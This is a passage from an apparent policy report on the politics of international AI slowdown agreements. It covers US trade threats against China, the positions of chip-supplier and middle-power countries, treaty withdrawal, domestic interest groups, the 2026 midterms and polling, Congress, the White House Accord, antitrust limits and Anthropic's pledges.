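In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a much larger penalty. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get both countries to slow down. This plan could work even if Chinese leaders think AI is safe, because they would only have to care about trade.

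In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, China would prefer restraint against a rival that complied only if the expected penalty for racing were above 4.5. If China thought there was a 50% chance that Washington would carry out the threat, the penalty itself would have to be above 9, and at 20% it would have to be above 22.5. The proposal therefore depends on how much damage throttling would do and how likely Beijing thinks it is.

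In 2024 the United States imported about $440 billion of goods from China, a little over 2% of China's output. If a year's new models add half a percent to output, as in the earlier example, losing all those sales might outweigh the economic cost of a one- or two-year delay, but it would not outweigh that of a ten-year halt. China also wouldn't lose all these sales. After Trump raised tariffs to 145% in 2025, American purchases of Chinese goods fell by 20%, but China more than made up for it elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. and China created a new 'Trade Board'* (2026).

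*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade published by China Focus, applies the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for successful economic pressure. The target must need the trade more than the state applying the pressure does, must be unable to replace it, and must be able to tolerate the concession demanded. Andrade finds that American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. Firms moved their orders to Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan, and China would not accept permanent American dominance, however strong the economic pressure.

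Goldstein and Salib's plan does better on the last condition, since China would find a slowdown by both countries easier to accept than indefinite inferiority. But this is true only if the terms let China catch up. If both countries halved their speed from where they are now, China would still be behind when the deal ended.

China can also retaliate. Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute, an American economic research centre, argues that China could do more damage to the United States than it would suffer at every level of a trade conflict, according to Fakti.bg's *The US needs China more than it wants*. China controls 80% to 90% of the production of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, aircraft and machinery. It also supplies simple chips, and raw materials for the generic medicines that Americans buy from India.

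The events of 2025 make the threat less believable. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* recounts that Trump backed down after China retaliated. According to Posen, Washington made concessions on tariffs, technology controls and visas to restore the flow of rare earths. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade was also reshaping American chip policy. A government that gave way over its own tariffs would struggle to persuade Beijing that it would accept shortages for the sake of pacing.

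Supporters of the threat can answer that even if China can manage without American trade, it still depends on trade with the rest of the world. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul thinks the United States depends less on China than China does on the global economy. He still opposes a full separation, which he says would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. A joint threat by the United States, Europe and Japan would leave China fewer other buyers. But in *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum*, Furman (2026) asked the US trade representative why the administration was putting tariffs on Canada and Europe instead of joining with them against China.

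Washington could make the threat more credible by stockpiling rare earths and medicines first, but that takes time and China would notice. A threat that wouldn't start a trade war might work as well. American companies could hold new models back from release for longer, which would deprive Chinese developers of models to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. On its own, holding models back would probably not persuade China to stop, since Beijing has already given up better chips for independence.

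Even a threat that gets a state to sign an agreement may not get it to comply. In 2020, after two years of tariffs, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports, but the Los Angeles Times reports that these purchases never materialised. The two-page document governing the two countries' new Board of Trade doesn't specify who decides whether a side has kept its commitments. If China agreed under pressure to pace AI development, the United States would have to stay ready to apply that pressure for as long as the deal lasted.

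### The countries that supply the chips

The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea have no AI developer that rivals the leading American and Chinese ones, but chip controls won't work without them. Their companies would lose sales under the controls, so their governments would need reasons of their own to join.

ASML and its German suppliers have a large market in China. Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment there doubled between 2022 and 2023 and doubled again the next year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China. It targets ASML's older machines and etching and deposition tools from the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. The Netherlands and Japan would lose business to protect an American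 lead, which is a bad deal for them unless they also fear what China would do with the machines.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks for lessons in CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Its members needed American protection and had little trade with the Soviet Union to lose, yet some companies cheated. In the early 1980s, Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Today's suppliers have far more business with China than Japan and Norway had with the Soviet Union.

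South Korea's memory makers have factories in China, which Beijing could target in retaliation. They might also lose sales under a hardwired pause, because a chip with the model etched into it may need much less of their fast memory. TSMC could replace some of its lost business by making inference chips.

Taiwan is the most awkward case. China claims the island and would object to its joining a treaty as a state, although inspectors would most need to visit the factories of TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Taiwan could take part without joining as a state. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory, and international inspectors already visit its nuclear plants. But many Taiwanese hope that the world's need for their chips helps deter an invasion, so they may want a guarantee of protection before accepting a treaty that makes those chips less important.

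Scher and colleagues propose a treaty governed by an executive council, which countries with leverage over AI development could join. Membership would give supplier countries a say in return for their lost sales. But the proposal also calls for few decision-makers so that the council can act quickly, and each added member makes that harder.

### Middle powers and places to move to

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens propose starting a coalition without the two leaders. Middle powers would agree to deter and prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. The paper argues that a middle power acting alone can't win a race or stop a superpower. Its remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", the paper's term for allying with a superpower and hoping that the winner will respect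 its sovereignty, and even that fails if the superpower loses control of its AI.

The coalition would be strongest if it included the chip suppliers, because the United States can't train frontier models for long without new chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. But its members would face Barrett's problem, since each would risk American or Chinese retaliation and would be safe from superintelligence whether or not it had helped. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American forces for their defence, so to join they would have to believe that American AI was a greater danger than losing that protection.

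Forethought, a research organisation, instead suggests that middle powers secure access to frontier AI, build up the factories, robots and semiconductors that powerful AI will need, and keep any nuclear deterrent they have. It advises them against developing frontier AI themselves, since catching up with the United States would be very hard.

Governments have reason to doubt that access will last. Washington suspended foreign access to some of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 and had lifted the restrictions by July. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) describes American policy as de facto licensing, with officials deciding who may use which model, and thinks China is moving in the same direction. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI* warns that foreign customers who lose access will turn to competitors and may not come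 back.

In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium, and a year later Brazil agreed to buy reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany. Any AI agreement that asks countries to do without their own frontier models in return for access to someone else's would have to stop the supplier from cutting them off at will. A promise from several suppliers would be safer than one from the United States alone.

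A country that stays outside the treaty could also attract developers who want to escape the rules. They wouldn't need to move their staff, because companies can rent chips across borders. The US has faced this problem with its export controls. According to GZERO Media, the US rule of November 2026 covers foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Treaty members would have to decide whether to monitor such countries, persuade them to join or cut off their chip supply. Cutting off chips becomes less effective as training needs fewer of them.

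Following the example of the Montreal Protocol, members could also refuse to use models trained outside the agreement, which would remove most of the commercial reason to move training elsewhere. But border controls can't stop people from downloading open-weight models, and the refusal would be expensive. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. If China stayed out, American companies would have to replace those models.

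### Leaving

Many treaties let members leave lawfully. Pomerleau (2020) points out in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* that the United States could withdraw from the Paris climate agreement without penalty. The country has left, rejoined and left again. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when it was going to miss its target. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice to withdraw. North Korea used years of civilian cooperation under the treaty to build up its nuclear knowledge, then left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

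A state that leaves an AI agreement can gain as much as one that cheats, and it doesn't have to hide. If it kept its chips and had a breakout time of seven months, a three-month notice period would give other governments ten months to respond, as long as it didn't start training before the notice expired. A longer notice period would help only if inspectors stayed until it ended. After North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UN Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to require countries to return equipment if they withdrew. AI chips sold under an agreement could carry the same condition, and remote locks might enforce it, but neither would do much about chips China had made for itself.

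Making an agreement hard to leave also makes joining less attractive, for the reason Fearon gave. A government that isn't sure how dangerous AI is may sign only if it can withdraw when the evidence changes. A scheduled review where members could relax the limits together might meet that need without letting one country leave first and gain a head start.

### Counting the members a plan needs

A proposal should first identify the countries the agreement can't work without. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it, so no country had to bear the costs while most of the others stayed out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set too strict a condition. All 44 countries on a named list must ratify it, several have refused, and it has never entered into force. An AI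 treaty might reasonably require ratification by the United States, China and the main chip-supplying countries before it takes effect. If it also required ratification by every country that could one day host a large data centre, any of them could block it.

For each necessary country, an author should then compare what its government would get by joining at the start, by staying out while others joined, and by joining and later leaving. The second option matters because, as Barrett's example shows, a country may want the treaty to exist but still prefer that others take on its obligations. The comparison can change as models improve and chips spread, so a plan meant to last ten years also needs estimates for the later years.

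An author who proposes penalties also has to say which country would impose them, what that country would lose by doing so, and whether it has ever accepted such a loss before. Chip suppliers that lose sales by punishing a non-member may need compensation from the other members. If the plan relies on trade threats against China, the author should explain what has changed since 2025 and what the United States would do if China cut off its supply of rare earths.

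## Who gains and loses inside each country

A government that signs an AI agreement commits companies, generals and voters who took no part in the talks, and some of them can undo it. In his model of two-level games, Putnam used the term "win-set" for the agreements that a government could get accepted at home. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose the US Senate would accept a delay of up to 12 months in American AI development, and Beijing insists on at least six. Any delay between six and 12 months would be acceptable to both. If lobbyists got the Senate's limit down to four months, no deal would be possible, even though neither president had changed his mind. Inspectors and penalties can deter deliberate cheating, but they can't prevent a breach that happens because a president lost a vote at home.

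Olson's work explains why a small group with a lot at stake is likely to win such votes. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and benefit 260 million adults by $100 each. The country would gain $16 billion overall. But a company that could lower the rule's chances by five percentage points would save $100 million on average, so it has good reason to pay for a campaign. A voter who writes to her senator stands to gain $100 at most and will hardly affect the result.

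### What each American group has at stake

| Group | Training halt | Pacing | Ordinary regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Lose their next models and much of their value | A delay, which costs most if competitors don't slow down | Pay for tests and audits, which small competitors can afford less easily |
| Chip makers | Lose sales of training chips | Slower growth in sales | Little change |
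| Investors | Large losses on shares priced for growth | Later returns | Small losses |
| Armed forces | Lose better models, but so do rivals if they halt too | A delay, and perhaps a lead | Little change if military use is exempt |
| Members of Congress | Please worried voters, anger donors and China hawks | The same, less strongly | Credit for acting, at low cost |
| State governments | Lose data-centre investment | Lose some of it | Lose power if federal law overrides theirs |
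| Unions | Slower automation, fewer construction jobs | The same, less strongly | Limits on how employers use AI |
| Voters | Less risk and disruption, fewer new products | The same, less strongly | Some protection, at little direct cost |

These are rough judgments, and some groups, such as unions, are divided. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI, while construction unions want the work of building data centres. Neither issue has much to do with limits on the size of training runs.

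Chip makers have the most to lose from a halt, and Nvidia has shown how much influence one company can have. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the US government agreed to sales of the H200 to China after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Huang resigned in November over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump and his vice president pressed the board to take him back, and it did after 11 days. But the scandal strengthened Nvidia's opponents, and the leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

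### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic also gave money to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not be spent on elections.

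AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote a New York AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. (Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million.) Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

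After that the networks became cautious. By late October they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, Sledge found. Leading the Future's largest bet on such a race, $4.8 million for a Republican senator in South Carolina, failed. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

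These results are weak evidence that AI money can swing elections. The money may still affect laws, because a politician who saw what Bores faced might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that wouldn't show up in election results. The sources of the money also fit Olson's theory. Voters who worry about AI didn't organise a large fund of their own, and much of the money on their side came from a company with a great deal at stake. A complete halt has had no comparable backer. Irreplaceable, a group that wants a halt, began its campaign only in December, with a seven-figure budget, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

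### What voters want

In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans surveyed said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

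The parties differ, though it isn't clear by how much. In that poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) found a much smaller gap, 71% to 66%.

A politician who wants to slow AI down therefore has more public support than the talk of a race suggests. But someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to halt it. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither poll shows how many people would still want to slow down if they expected doing so to let China overtake the United States.

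Many voters also worry about AI for reasons other than superintelligence. Seven in ten think AI will cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but nearly nine in ten said the cost of living was a major factor, according to Khaama Press' *Democrats Win Control of US House and Senate in Midterm* (2026). Congress could respond to worries about jobs and electricity bills without restricting any training runs.

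Most Americans seem to have wanted more restraint on AI for years without getting it. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that 72% of voters wanted slower development, in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Three years later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reported that 65% of Americans in a University of Pennsylvania survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

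### Votes in Congress

Democrats will take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Trump could still veto a bill that passed, and has threatened to veto the Democrats' agenda, according to KSL's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026). Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted and no Democrat defected.

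The Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence will have to start again, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. Its sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won. But Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, is unsure whether moderate Democrats will support it, and a veto-proof majority would be much harder to reach. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also address rival states by making it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. But Congress can't make an unwilling president negotiate well.

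Ordinary regulation has better prospects. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement and to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author has not yet accepted the changes, Lau and colleagues report. In early December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Some incoming committee leaders oppose even the plan for a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their own powers.

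US states may act sooner, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. State laws can require companies that do business there to run tests and report incidents. But the Constitution bars states from making treaties, so they can't offer China anything in return for restraint.

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia 71 to 26 in 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. In 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which got 48 votes. The Harris brothers have good reason to call an AI treaty a non-starter in the present Senate.

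The United States can also make agreements in other ways. Congress approved the 1972 limits on offensive missiles by ordinary majorities in both chambers. A president can also act alone, as Barack Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Acting alone is the quickest method, but the next president can leave the agreement just as quickly, as Donald Trump did with the Iran deal in 2018.

### The White House Accord

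While Congress was still debating, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor assess whether the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board is to oversee all of this.

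No one can enforce these promises, because the accord isn't a law, creates no regulator and sets no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can hire its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to examine. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The head of Microsoft attended the meeting but didn't sign.

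The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have an auditor would take some legal risk. But the accord's wording is loose enough that almost any audit would count. The accord covers how carefully companies develop AI but not how fast, so a company could keep every promise and still race.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

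If the signatories went further and agreed to slow down together, they could break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output much like price-fixing. Good intentions are not a defence. An engineers' society once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978 and said that such arguments should be made to Congress.

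One company can slow down alone, and competitors can usually share safety research. But to agree on a slower pace, they would need an antitrust exemption, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver. Congress granted something similar in a 2006 law that lets companies developing drugs and vaccines against biological attacks coordinate under federal supervision, with limited protection from antitrust suits. A law that set the pace would be legally safer for AI companies than an exemption, because companies obeying a law are not conspiring. An American exemption also wouldn't protect them in Europe, which has its own competition law.

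### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

Anthropic has voluntarily delayed a model, but it has also weakened a promise to pause training. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whether or not it was ahead of its competitors. In February 2026, it replaced that pledge with a policy of pausing only if it had a significant lead.

Pausing only when well ahead is a reasonable policy for a company that expects less careful competitors to overtake it. But if every company follows this policy and the leading companies are within a few months of one another, none of them will pause. A law or an enforceable agreement could solve that problem, but more individual pledges could not.

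Nine months later Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Its competitors did not match the delay. Google released its four new models that autumn, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by December. Some of this happened before Anthropic's delay began, so we can't treat it as a response. We also can't yet tell whether Anthropic lost any customers because of the delay, since a model that starts training in January won't reach them until months later.

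Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November, so it will have to explain future delays to many more investors. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can lawfully weigh the public interest against profit. But they can also decide that the public is better served if Anthropic stays ahead, so its legal form doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

### Warning or protection

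The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, because it can keep competitors out. If every AI developer had to pay $10 million a year for audits, the cost would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $50 million. Regulatory capture goes further, because the regulator itself comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

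Some evidence fits a sincere warning better than a self-interested one. Amodei wanted mandatory tests for loss of control and other dangers by June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and he wrote that Anthropic would give its legislative proposals substantial financial backing. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. The bill would pause their employers' most advanced work, so it is hard to see how they would profit from it.

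Other evidence fits protection better. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic harm, Common Dreams reports. OpenAI called for regulation in 2023 while lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law, according to Vox. Karpf says Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

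Both readings can be true of the same company, or even the same person. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. The laws had the same effect whatever their supporters' motives. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it. An author can apply a similar test to any company by asking whether it has backed a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors.

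### Interests inside China

Reporters can trace American campaign donations through public records, but nothing similar exists for China, where officials and companies mostly argue in private. Outsiders have to infer who wants what from policy drafts, appointments and punishments.

Xi and the party leadership want economic growth, independence from foreign technology and control over what people read. A halt would endanger growth, and they might see it as endangering technological independence too. Ordinary regulation helps them control what people read, so they have much less reason to resist it. The armed forces and security services presumably want better models for the same reasons as their American counterparts, but there is almost no public evidence of how hard they push for them.

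China's internet regulator is responsible for controlling information, while its industry ministry and economic planners are responsible for growth. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, which seven agencies issued together in July, required only effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted models that companies did not offer to the public. The change looks like a compromise between ministries after complaints from companies and academics, but outsiders did not see the negotiations.

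Local governments subsidise data centres and compete to attract AI companies, so they would lose investment under a halt and might help local companies evade one. Researchers disagree about how strongly local officials care about growth. Li and Zhou found in 2005 that Chinese provincial leaders with faster-growing economies were more likely to win promotion. Shih, Adolph and Liu found in 2012 that connections and education mattered more and that growth didn't help.

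Chinese companies have the same commercial interests as American ones and fewer ways to defend them. In 2020 Chinese regulators blocked the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to begin. The next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion. The Communist Party could therefore probably impose a slowdown on large AI developers faster than Washington could. These cases don't show whether it would maintain a slowdown while unemployment rose or an American company pulled ahead.

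Chinese researchers have some influence but can't campaign against the government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, joined Western colleagues in Beijing to call for limits on dangerous AI, including systems that improve themselves without human approval. Seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments that December, but these have the same weakness as the White House Accord. The public puts less pressure on the leadership to slow down. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans, though the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole.

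### Lasting beyond the leaders who sign

A ten-year agreement signed in 2027 would span the American presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. If each had a 20% chance of producing a president who abandoned the agreement, it would have about a 51% chance of lasting the full term. At 10% per election, the chance would be about 73%. If Beijing expects the next president to withdraw from it, China has good reason to keep its training chips and research teams ready, and American officials may take those preparations as a sign of cheating.

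China's government isn't necessarily more reliable. Xi can stay in office indefinitely, but he is 73 and has no obvious successor, and the party holds its next congress in 2027. He can also change his mind, as he did in December 2022, when his government dropped most of its strict Covid controls within a few weeks after defending them for almost three years. Anyone who treats China as a single patient decision-maker has to explain why its AI policy would be more stable than its Covid policy was.

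A proposal should therefore state what legal form the agreement would take in each country, who could end it, and how quickly. Congress can make leaving harder. A 2023 law forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, though no court has tested it. A similar law for AI would reassure other governments somewhat, but it would have to pass the same Congress that found the agreement hard to approve.

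A proposal should also identify people in each country who would lose if the agreement ended, and who are few enough to organise and have enough at stake to defend it. Worried voters are numerous but poorly organised, and they may lose interest. Makers of inference-only chips would have a strong interest in keeping a ban on training chips, just as companies that sold substitutes for the chemicals banned under the Montreal Protocol had an interest in keeping those bans. If a proposal creates no such group, it should give another reason to expect politicians to keep supporting the agreement.

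Finally, the plan should account for what happens when Trump's term ends in January 2029, since his successor may be keener to race than he is. If the agreement would probably end then, the plan should cover what the agreement would have achieved by that date and whether those gains would last.
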